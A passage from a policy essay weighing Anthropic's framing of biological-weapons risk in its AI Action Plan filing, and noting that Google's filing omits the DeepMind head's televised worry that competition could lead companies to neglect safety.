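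The last reply is that a company may describe a risk in terms that suit its reader. Calling biological weapons a national security threat is a sensible way to persuade officials who care about national security, and the danger is the same whatever it is called. A defender could add that asking the Trump administration for binding rules in early 2025 would have achieved nothing, so a company was better off requesting the testing capacity it might get. This is the most convincing defence of Anthropic's filing.

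But if companies leave out their concerns because they expect officials not to share them, the officials have less reason to change their minds. In April 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said on *60 Minutes* that he worried competition could lead companies to neglect safety. That worry does not appear in Google's filing for the Action Plan.
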